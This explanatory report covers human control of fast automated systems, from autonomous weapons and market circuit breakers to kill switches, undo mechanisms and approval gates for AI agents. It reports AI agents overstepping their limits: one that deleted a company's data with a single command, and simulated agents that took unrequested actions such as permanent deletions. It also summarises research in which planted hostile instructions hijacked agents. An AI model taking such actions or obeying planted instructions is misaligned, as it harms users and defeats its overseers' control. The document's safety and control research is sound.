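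In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments adopt binding international rules banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target and on the area and duration of use, as well as supervision that allows people to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A ship's gun that fires at missiles could probably meet the limits on targets, but people often could not intervene in time. Control over weapons this fast has to come mostly from restrictions that people set beforehand.

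Some military officers and analysts argue that a force that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. O'Shaughnessy's call for decisions "at the speed of relevance" is one version of this argument. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli agrees that slowing machines to human speed would give the advantage to an enemy who refuses to do the same. But he also thinks supervision at human speed is often a fiction. If a weapon acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can step in, he argues, it acted "in practice" without authority. The commander answers for the result without having made the decision, and an enemy can plan around the delay.

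Oktenli adds two problems that a faster supervisor would not solve. A machine may take hundreds of small steps a minute that are harmless individually but harmful together, so checking each step misses the danger. An enemy may also deceive the AI about what it is allowed to do. Oktenli therefore wants a mechanism outside the AI to hold a high-stakes action for a limited time and abort it if no authorisation arrives. A machine could still move or gather sensor data freely, but a strike that risks irreversible harm would need a person's approval.

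His claim about authority goes slightly too far. A commander who switches on a missile defence authorises it to shoot at missiles, and the rules of engagement had authorised the Patriot crew to defend themselves. But nobody had authorised shooting down a Tornado. Authority given in advance covers the situations people foresaw, and judgment is needed most in unforeseen ones.

Aborting by default is also safe only when doing nothing is safe. It suits a planned strike on a building that will still be there in an hour, but a ship whose defences wait for an answer and then stand down has lost the 16 seconds it had to act. For strikes on targets that can escape or shoot first, the proposal does give up some speed. Oktenli does not say how large this military loss would be, but it at least falls on actions where a mistake would be permanent.

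### What governments have agreed, and what is in writing

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In November of that year, the 128 countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and failed to agree even on a mandate to negotiate one, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Talks will continue until 2028. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the outcome to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a mandate. The final text leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to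 more talks* (2026).

Few countries oppose a treaty. In a 2023 UN vote, 164 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons and five opposed it. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. But countries that support a treaty in principle can still define autonomous weapons very differently. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. A ban based on that definition would permit a weapon whose off switch no operator could reach in time.

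The United States and China have also discussed the subject directly. The day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a Patriot battery's decision to fire, but the second might not. The second would also allow a person to approve an operation and leave every later attack to machines.

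Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

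The written commitments on nuclear weapons are clearer but still not binding. In November 2024 the White House said that President Biden and Xi had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary echoed this, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. At a summit in Seoul two months earlier, China had declined to sign a declaration on military AI that included a similar principle, Fortune (2024) reported.

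China and the United States also have a written plan for communicating in a crisis. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A working channel could help leaders who have 30 minutes to find out whether a launch was an accident, but it could not interrupt an exchange between machines that ends before anyone can make a call.

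## Limits, halts and kill switches that work without waiting for a person

When nobody has time to answer a crisis hotline, a machine can still stop another machine by following a rule that people wrote beforehand. Stock markets have used such rules since the late 1980s and now apply them to single orders, single stocks and the whole market.

### Checking orders before they leave the firm

Software can check an order in microseconds, so the easiest time to stop a bad one is before it reaches an exchange. The SEC made such checks compulsory six months after the flash crash, under Rule 15c3-5. According to the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), a broker with direct access to a market needs controls that block orders above "pre-set credit or capital thresholds", as well as orders that look like mistakes. The broker sets a threshold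 for each customer and for its own trading. A simple version of the check, which the software runs on every new order, is:

> value of positions + value of orders still waiting + value of the new order ≤ limit

Suppose a customer has a $10 million limit, holds $6 million of shares, and has $3 million of orders waiting. The software would reject a new $1.5 million order because it would bring the total to $10.5 million. The software has to count waiting orders because a fast program can send hundreds of orders before the exchange reports the first trade.

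Limiting the size of each order would not have the same effect. Knight Capital's 4 million unwanted trades added an average of about $1,660 each to its positions, so nearly all of them would have looked harmless individually. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, but Knight's software did not enforce the firm's $2 million limit.

The rule doesn't say how high a limit should be, and the SEC's staff left that to each firm's "reasonable business judgment", as Mondaq reported in 2014. This is sensible, since a limit that suits a small investor would put a market maker out of business. But a firm has an incentive to set its limit too high, because it loses trade every time a low limit blocks a good order, while a high limit hurts it only in a rare accident.

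Inspectors still find weaknesses in firms' trading controls. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that set unreasonable limits, and firms that raised a limit during the day without ensuring that it came down again. Others relied on several control systems without considering their combined limits. If four systems each allow $5 million, a fault that affects all of them can build up $20 million. Some firms also left certain types of order out of their checks for mistakes. The chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply with the rule, according to Mondaq, so at least one senior person has a reason to ask about them.

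### How a falling stock reaches a pause

Pre-trade limits can't prevent a crash in which many firms sell at once, each within its own limit, so US exchanges also restrict how far the price of a single stock can move in a short time. The SEC approved their "limit up–limit down" plan as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current rules. Software averages the price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that reference price. If the previous closing price was above $3, the band is 5% either side for members of the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and for many exchange-traded funds, and 10% for most other stocks. Cheaper shares have wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for those index members and funds, and for other shares below $3.

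If a large company's reference price is $25, its shares can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. A pause then comes about like this:

1. Sellers lower their prices until the best offer is $23.75. The stock enters a "limit state", and nobody can trade below that price.
2. For 15 seconds, buyers can take the shares on offer at $23.75, and sellers can cancel. If all those offers go, normal trading continues.
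3. If any remain after 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.
4. The exchange reopens the stock with an auction, as Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* explains. It can first extend the pause by another five minutes, according to the LULD Operating Committee.

If the pause comes in the last ten minutes of the trading day, the exchange does not reopen the stock and goes straight to its closing procedure.

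In 2025 stocks entered a limit state 97,195 times. About one in nine of these led to a pause, for a total of 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day. The 15-second wait before a pause gives trading programs plenty of time to place orders, but it is hardly long enough for a person to find out why a price has dropped. If the price fell only because buyers were briefly scarce, new orders usually arrive during the wait. When they don't, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes, which gives people time to investigate.

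### Halting the whole market

A fall in an index triggers market-wide halts. The table gives the current thresholds in the United States and South Korea, where exchanges used their halts unusually often in 2026. The Korean "sidecar" stops only program trading, in which software buys or sells many shares together.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous close | All share trading stops for at least 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
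| US, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Korea, sidecar | KOSPI 200 futures move 5% or more for one minute | Program orders in that direction stop for five minutes |
| Korea, levels 1 and 2 | KOSPI index falls 8% or 15% | Trading stops for 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |
| Korea, level 3 | KOSPI index falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The Korean figures for the full halts come from Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), which also reports that the first level requires the fall to last more than a minute. This condition prevents a single bad trade from halting the market, but it also lets a fast crash continue for an extra minute before trading stops.

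### Pauses for people and pauses for machines

A 20-minute halt gives people time to read the news, call a client and change their minds. Other pauses are far too short for that and affect only which machine acts first.

The stock exchange IEX, for example, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. The SEC approved IEX as a full exchange with this delay in 2016. Suppose a pension fund has an order on IEX to buy at the midpoint of the best prices elsewhere, and the midpoint drops from $20.00 to $19.98. A very fast trader could notice the drop first and sell to the fund at the old price. The coil delays the trader's order long enough for IEX to update the fund's price to $19.98. This makes the market fairer to slower traders, but the delay is too short for a person to intervene, since even a one-second reaction takes nearly 3,000 times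 as long.

Neil Johnson, who had led the search for price jumps too fast for people to react to, warned that nobody knew how such delays would affect the whole network of exchanges. *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) describes half a second of trading in the energy company Suncor, during which three batches of late price reports reached the market. A few milliseconds after each batch, the price's behaviour changed sharply. Johnson thinks trading programs mistook each batch for a burst of new activity and responded to it.

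This is one example from before IEX became an exchange, and it shows only an association. It also involves a different kind of delay, in which prices arrive in a bunch and can look like a burst of trading. A constant delay shifts every message equally, so the gaps between them stay the same. Johnson's broader and stronger point is that regulators approved the delay without data that could show its effect on other exchanges, and researchers could not easily check because records detailed to the microsecond were too expensive for most of them.

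A pause too short for people to act can still prevent harm. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash probably helped because more orders could solve the problem, and the pause gave them time to arrive. A pause that short would not have helped Knight Capital, because its faulty program would have started again as soon as trading resumed.

### How halts have performed

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities almost 1,300 times, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. The pauses affected fewer than 500 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Some funds briefly lost more than a third of their price although the shares they owned had fallen much less. Arbitrageurs normally buy a fund that has become too cheap, but they struggled to value funds when some of the shares those funds owned were paused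 or had not yet opened. Each pause followed the rules, but together the pauses made prices less reliable. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a stock after a pause.

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. The index fell far enough to trigger both halts on 4 January and again on 7 January, when its loss reached 7% only about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the breaker from 8 January.

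The US version did better in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days (9, 12, 16 and 18 March), and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index didn't reach the 13% threshold after trading resumed on any of those days, though it closed 12% down on 16 March. A group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the halts and concluded that they had calmed the market and done no harm, but the exchanges were judging their own system.

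South Korea's automatic trading curbs are the most recent example, and by far the most often triggered. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counted 43 sidecars on the main KOSPI market by 30 July, compared with 26 in all of 2008. On 28 and 29 July a sidecar stopped program selling, but prices kept falling until the exchange halted the whole market. On 6 November the exchange used a full circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

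That halt began at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the market opened. The 20-minute halt and the 10-minute auction after it would have ended at 9:33, and Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports a sidecar at 9:34. Traders evidently hadn't changed their minds, but they were reacting to a fall in US technology shares the night before and had already had hours to think about it, so another half hour was unlikely to make much difference.

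Continued selling after a halt does not prove that the halt failed. If bad news makes shares worth less, their prices should fall, and a halt can only make the fall more orderly. Lee quotes the economist Shin Se-don, who considered the July fall an inevitable correction in an overheated market. To measure a halt's effect, researchers would need to know how the same day would have gone without one.

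### The magnet effect

The prospect of a trading halt may speed up the fall that triggers it. If traders expect the market to stop after a 7% fall, those who want to sell that day have a reason to hurry as the index approaches that level. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose a trader expects to sell at a price 0.5% higher by waiting an hour, unless a halt comes first, in which case the price afterwards will be 3% lower. If *h* is the probability of a halt, selling now is better when:

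> 3h > 0.5 × (1 − h), which means h > 1/7

A 15% chance of a halt is enough to make this trader sell immediately. That sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises *h* for everyone else.

China's regulator blamed a magnet effect when it dropped its breaker, and the last two minutes of trading on 7 January fit that explanation. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two US thresholds, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt could expect the market to close very soon. But Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, and shares fell by about another 5% on 11 January, when the breaker was no longer in force.

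Lee reports that critics of the Korean sidecar make the same argument and add that unfilled orders can build up during the five minutes and flood in afterwards. Yet the exchange had used the sidecar 49 times on the main market by late September, and full halts only ten times by early November, so most sidecars evidently did not end in a full halt. The comparison is rough because some of the sidecars followed price rises, which cannot lead to a halt.

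The effect is hard to detect because a price near a threshold is likely to reach it anyway. Imagine an index that moves up or down in equal small steps, with equal probability. If it is already down *x*%, with *x* between 5 and 7, then:

> chance of falling to 7% before recovering to 5% = (x − 5) ÷ 2

The chance of a halt is 50% when the index is down 6% and 90% when it is down 6.8%, even if no one rushes to sell. A magnet effect would have to produce faster selling or more frequent halts than this sort of baseline predicts. The halts in the first minutes of a trading day are especially poor evidence of one, because overnight news had already taken the index most of the way to the halt threshold.

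The magnet effect is probably real in some designs, and China's closely spaced thresholds look like the worst case. Halts can still be useful, but the distance between thresholds matters, and so does what traders expect to happen at the next one. Hong Kong's exchange avoids part of the problem by letting trading in a major stock continue within a price band for five minutes after a sharp move, so traders who want to sell can still try to.

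### Where a threshold fails

Sandberg objects more generally that a breaker stops the events its designers described in advance but may let through anything else, "creating a false sense of security". He argues that to work properly, a breaker must measure the right thing, and the measurement must reach the threshold whenever trading should stop and only then, but any of these conditions can fail.

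**False alarms.** On 27 October 1997 the New York Stock Exchange closed early because the Dow Jones index had fallen by 550 points. That was only about 7%, and the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, thought the closure unnecessary. Share prices had risen so much since the exchange set its thresholds in points that an ordinary bad day could now trigger a halt. The exchanges switched to percentages, but a percentage threshold still triggers a halt regardless of why prices moved. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) notes that the sidecar's trigger does not distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief imbalance caused by one large program trade.

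A limit also gives a false alarm when it blocks a correct price. US exchanges planned to begin overnight trading in December 2026, when few people are awake to trade. The SEC approved price bands for those hours in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). From 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., most stocks may trade only from 20% below the lower of two evening prices to 20% above the higher. A share that closed at $50 and last traded at $55 by 7:45 p.m. would have a band from $40 to $66. The band stays fixed all night, so if the company announces at 10 p.m. that its main product is unsafe, and its shares are then worth $25, nobody can trade at that price until 4 a.m. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges accept this drawback in return for protection against mistaken trades, and expect the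 bands to materially affect only a minority of stocks.

**Missed events.** During the day the bands follow the price, so a slow enough collapse never triggers a pause. If a stock falls steadily by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is about 2.5% above the current price. The reference price can lag by roughly another percentage point, because the software updates it only when the new average differs by at least 1%. The total gap stays within the 5% band, so the stock can lose 45% of its value in an hour without a pause. People have time to notice such a fall, so the omission is defensible, but only if somebody is watching, and a supervisor who assumes that the breaker will catch any collapse may not be watching.

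An automatic limit can fail because it measures the wrong thing. On 24 August 2015 the software measured each fund's own price correctly, but the rule did not use the value of the shares inside the fund, which the software needed to tell whether the fund was mispriced. Sandberg's subtler example is a change in how closely different prices move together. This can be an early sign of trouble across the financial system even while each price and trading volume looks normal.

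### Limits that need no diagnosis

A limit on total exposure answers much of this objection, because it restricts how much a firm can lose whatever the cause. Knight's loss was about 7% of the positions it had built up. If its software had enforced a $100 million limit and the same proportion applied:

> largest loss ≈ $100 million × 7% = $7 million

The router would have reached that limit in about 41 seconds at its average rate. The limit would have worked without the software identifying the fault, and it would also have contained the losses from a false price feed or a mistyped order. Designers still have to set the limit beforehand, but deciding how much the firm could afford to lose is easier than predicting everything that might go wrong.

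The same idea works outside finance if the harm accumulates in units that software can count. CrowdStrike could have capped the number of machines that received an update before enough of them had reported back. A cap of 10,000 would have limited the faulty update to about 1 in 800 of the machines it crashed.

Exposure limits protect best against large losses that build up in many small steps, and poorly against a single irreversible act. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data sent one command, which even a limit of two commands an hour would have allowed. A limit on how much data one command may delete would have blocked it, but someone has to think of limiting that quantity beforehand. A limit on the number of tips would not have stopped the false murder tip in Philadelphia, because the first tip did the harm.

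### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a system's activity at once, whether a person or a machine triggers it. If a person has to trigger it, it depends on that person noticing the problem, understanding it and deciding in time. Knight's staff could disconnect the router but did not know when they should. A written rule such as "disconnect if positions pass $50 million and nobody can explain them within a minute" shortens the decision without automating it.

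John McDermid, a safety engineer, describes an "automated off switch" in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), and gives the suspension of share trading as an example. Such a switch is suitable when people can't intervene in time and simply shutting the system down is acceptable. Before turning the system on, its operators need good evidence that the switch will detect the problem in every situation the system may face, act before the harm occurs, and be safe and secure itself. Security matters because anyone who can falsely trigger an exchange's off switch can close the market.

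McDermid considers human control "always possible", because even when people can't intervene during operation, they can decide whether to put the system into use. That decision is a form of control, but it gives people only one chance to get things right, when they know the least about how the system behaves. An operator who has only this kind of control should not describe it as an ability to intervene.

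A kill switch for an AI agent also has to stop more than the model. Stopping the model prevents new commands but doesn't recall those it has already sent. Shutting down the PocketOS agent completely nine seconds after it acted would not have prevented the deletion, because the hosting company's servers had already carried it out. Programs an agent has started and tasks it has scheduled may also still run. A useful switch would therefore also cancel the agent's login credentials, so that other systems reject any later commands, and stop everything the agent had started. It would work better still if the agent could not change it.

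### What stopping leaves behind

Stopping a system is safe only if the state it leaves behind is safe. Halts work well in markets partly because an exchange that pauses trading leaves everyone holding what they held before. Stopping a single firm's trading program can be riskier. Suppose a program buys $10 million of a fund and is about to sell $10 million of the shares inside it, to profit from a small price difference. If a kill switch stops the program between the two steps, the firm is left with an unintended $10 million bet on the market, and a 3% fall costs it $300,000. Knight was left with a much larger unintended position after it stopped its router.

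Software agents can leave the same kind of half-finished work. An agent that moves 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each old copy as it goes, may stop after 4,000. Neither database is complete, and a program that reads only one of them will miss thousands of customers. Designers can avoid this by having the agent copy and check everything before it deletes anything, so an interruption at any point leaves at least one complete set. Database programs can protect smaller jobs similarly by applying a group of changes either completely or not at all. Without either protection, somebody may need to roll the system back after the stop.

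Switching off a moving machine can be the most dangerous option. If a drone has a navigation fault over a crowd, cutting its power makes it fall. McDermid explains that such systems have to keep operating until they reach a "minimum risk state" and can stop. A car usually does this by pulling over, which may take a few tens of seconds. A ship might need several days to reach port, or could hold its position and wait for a rescue crew.

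That journey counts towards the time to stop, and it can be by far the longest part. If a car needs 30 seconds to reach the side of the road, someone has to give the command at least 30 seconds before the point of no return. The car also has to drive safely during those 30 seconds, although something has just gone wrong with it. McDermid considers this the hardest kind of control to demonstrate, because engineers must show that the system will keep operating safely despite failures, including failures of its AI components. If the program that recognises obstacles is faulty, the car cannot rely on it to find a clear space to park. The car needs another way to find one, or has to brake where it is and risk being hit from behind.

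## Delaying, undoing and approving actions

A software agent can often run at full speed while its results sit in a draft, a queue or a copy. This gives people time to check the results before they take effect or correct them afterwards. A car's movements can't be held back this way, so a faulty car has to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop.

### One mistake in three places

Suppose a plumbing firm's AI agent closes each job by entering the final price in the job file, charging the customer's card and e-mailing a receipt. One job costs $240, but the agent misreads the price as $420 and finishes all three steps in four seconds. The firm's options for dealing with the error depend on what it set up beforehand.

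| Mechanism | Job file | Card | E-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Shows the new price without saving it | Shows the amount without charging it | Shows the text without sending it |
| Staged release | Changes a few jobs first | Charges a few customers first | E-mails a few customers first |
| Undo period | Keeps the change as a draft for a while | Reserves the money and collects it later | Holds the message before sending it |
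| Soft deletion | Hides the old version instead of erasing it | No help | No help |
| Snapshot | Restores the old version | No help | No help |
| Compensating action | Enters the right price | Refunds $180 | Sends a correction |

A dry run leaves nothing to undo, but it helps only if a person or a program compares the $420 with the plumber's own note. The real run also has to match the dry run. An AI agent that generates its commands again may generate different ones, so it is safer for the software to save the proposed commands and run exactly those.

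Card payments can have an undo period because a business can authorise a payment, which reserves the customer's money, and collect it up to several days later. If the firm cancels before collecting, the customer pays nothing. Some e-mail services similarly hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send". That is long enough for someone who spots a typo at once, but too short for the plumbing firm, where nobody is watching the agent. If the bookkeeper checks the day's jobs at 5 p.m., the firm should hold charges and receipts until 6 p.m. Customers then wait a few hours for a receipt, but the agent can still work at full speed.

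Staged release matters when the same mistake affects many jobs. If the agent misreads the price column for 500 jobs, a rule that it must close five and then wait would limit the overcharging to five customers. The rule limits the harm but doesn't reverse it. The wait also has to be longer than people take to notice the mistake. If customers usually complain after two days, a one-hour pause after the first five jobs would usually end before anyone complained, and all 500 charges would go through.

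Snapshots and soft deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting a volume, protect only data that the firm controls. Either method would restore the plumbing firm's old job file, though the restored file could conflict with later edits, as Waghmare and Sufi found. But neither method can reverse the charge in the bank's records or remove the receipt from the customer's inbox. Keeping old data is also a problem when there was a good reason to erase it, such as a customer's request.

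### Sagas

Compensating actions reach further, because a refund changes the bank's records too. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a systematic way to use them, called a saga, for long database jobs. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, explain how it works. The designer splits a job into steps, T1, T2 and so on, that each take effect separately. Each step has a compensating step, C1, C2 and so on. If the fourth step fails, the software runs:

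> T1, T2, T3, then C3, C2, C1

The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. At the plumbing firm, if the software can't e-mail the receipt, it refunds the card and then puts the old price back in the file. Designers can also put the hardest step to reverse last, so that any earlier failure prevents it, which is a good reason to charge the card before e-mailing the receipt.

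A saga would still not have caught the firm's mistake, because it starts compensating when a step fails and here every step succeeded. The price went into the file, the bank accepted the charge and the customer got the receipt. Somebody would have to notice the $420 and start the compensating steps. The refund may also arrive too late to prevent other harm, as it did for the tenant whose rent payment bounced. A compensating step can also fail, for example if the customer has closed the card account.

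### What researchers have built for AI agents

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a design built partly on snapshots. The AI model can only propose actions, and a separate program checks them and carries them out. Before it overwrites a file, deletes one or changes a configuration, that program saves a copy, which the user can restore with a command. By default it keeps up to 100 copies, for up to 30 days. If it discards the oldest copy whenever it reaches the limit, then:

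> recovery window in days = the smaller of 30 and (100 ÷ changes per day)

If an agent makes ten such changes a day, its user has ten days to find a mistake, but if it makes one every minute, the user has only an hour and 40 minutes. A faster agent therefore leaves less time to undo its work as well as less time to stop it. A limit based only on age would avoid this, but would need more storage.

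Fokou tested the checking program by giving it 280 harmful commands directly, as though an attacker had taken over the model. The default settings blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate commands. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. Fokou had already used gaps found in testing to improve the rules, so the scores partly reflect how well the rules fit these particular cases. Fokou reports no results for restoring anything after a harmful command has run, and acknowledges that the snapshots can't reverse a sent e-mail or a request to another company's service. The design relies on human approval for those actions and blocks them if nobody answers within five minutes.

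Chang and Geng applied sagas to teams of AI agents. Their design keeps a log of completed actions outside the model and uses separate agents to check the plan. They tested it in March 2025 on four planning puzzles. In one, friends are driving each other to a wedding when an accident at 1 p.m. triples travel times around the airport. The model DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which a driver left for the airport at 1 p.m., although that driver had already arrived there at 12:40. The outside log may be the most useful part of the design, because an agent that loses track of its actions cannot determine which ones to compensate for.

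However, the puzzles are weak evidence about undoing real actions, because they involved no real card charges or messages, and an imaginary car journey can always be cancelled. Newer models may also solve such puzzles without help.

### Why restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state, such as its conversation and plan. After a crash, the program can restore a checkpoint and the agent can continue from there. But this rolls back only the agent. If the plumbing firm's agent crashes just after charging the card, and the program restores it to the moment before, the bank still has the charge but the agent has no record of it, so it charges the customer again.

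Ordinary payment software guards against this by giving each payment a unique reference and reusing it for retries, so the bank recognises the repeat. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that an AI agent rewrites its request after a restore and may invent a new reference, so the repeat looks like a new payment. In their tests with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore led to none. Ten trials with one model can't show how often this happens elsewhere. But Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks (software for building agents) and found that none ensures an outside action happens exactly once.

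They propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second AI model would compare each new request with the log and return the earlier result if the agent had already made that payment. They have not built or tested this. The plumbing firm could more simply have ordinary software generate the reference from the job number, so that a second charge for the same job would carry the same reference whatever the agent wrote. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) compares how five frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint, and proposes a fix for the component that saves checkpoints.

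Researchers have given rollback little attention. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on the memory and other stored state of AI agents. Only 27, about 6%, offered any rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only correct a fact in the agent's memory, and Ding and colleagues say that reversing an effect on the outside world is rarer still. The count covers research, so it doesn't show how many commercial products can undo their agents' actions.

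*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found a similar gap in 63 public papers, technical documents and other sources. Forty of them clearly showed how the agent's use of tools was controlled, but only two clearly showed how anyone would recover from a wrong action. Companies may have recovery methods that they don't publish, but a customer choosing between agents can compare only what is public.

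### Setting approval by reversibility

When an action's effects cannot be undone, an approval gate can help only if it comes before the action. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint that appears after a payment or a delivered message "records consent too late".

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything it classes as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do. The plumbing firm might let its agent edit job files freely, but hold every charge above $300 and every e-mail that mentions such a charge. The $420 charge would wait for the bookkeeper, but an $80 job misread as $280 would still go through.

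A reviewer can also do more than accept or refuse an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six other responses: pausing the agent, escalating to someone else, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it and rolling it back. For example, the bookkeeper could change $420 to $240. Tallam has not yet tested the full design on working agents.

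Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that requires approval for actions in their classes R2 to R4, which are those that software cannot exactly undo by itself. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the gate also treats every later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. Reading a web page can count as sending data out, because the request may carry information to whoever runs the site.

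Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and marked where the gate would have triggered an approval request. In 949 of the runs, the original researchers had planted hostile instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 of the successes to a particular action. The other 1,209 runs were ordinary work. The last column of the table below gives the number of reviewers needed for 1,000 ordinary runs an hour, assuming each request takes 30 seconds to review.

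| Rule for asking | Harmful actions held, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 7.5 |
| By whether a tool reads or writes | 18 | 1,895 | 13.1 |
| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 | 13.1 |

The session-aware gate held 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more requests. But all of that gain depends on treating web reading as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted it as ordinary reading, the gate held 18 harmful actions, the same as the read/write rule. An office whose agents browse the web all day would probably get far more than nine extra requests.

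The replay also didn't include anyone approving or refusing actions, and a refusal might have changed what the agent did next. The 29 of 29 result therefore measures how often the gate would have required approval for a harmful action, not how often someone would have prevented it.

Saving copies of files first, so that changes to them no longer needed approval, removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in the recordings of ordinary work. Snapshots may remove more requests where agents mostly edit files.

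### The reviewers' workload

The session-aware gate asked about 1.57 times per ordinary run. For an organisation with 1,000 runs an hour:

> 1.57 × 1,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 47,000 seconds, or about 13 hours of reviewing per hour

That takes about 13 full-time reviewers working without pause, and a team with no spare time builds up long queues, as in the refund example. With 16 reviewers, each would be busy about 80% of the time. Agents would also wait often, since only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request.

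The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the figure of 30 seconds per request. At eight seconds, three or four reviewers could keep up, so an organisation could save money by having them spend less time on each request.

### How carefully people review

People sometimes approve or refuse an agent's actions within seconds. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action separately. They took 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per action, and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

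In this group, 88% let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight, but 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling, so they were not approving at random. Some approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller could welcome the phone call without having asked for it. But the 35% allowed a permanent deletion that the user hadn't requested, and fatigue is unlikely to explain this because the session lasted only a few minutes.

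Another group in the study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. They then saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but Yan cannot tell, because the designs differed in several ways and some people joined the second group later, without random assignment. The result still suggests that reducing requests alone won't make people more careful.

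Evidence of approval fatigue comes from longer sessions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of requests. That number alone proves little about their attention, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% if one request in 50 were bad.

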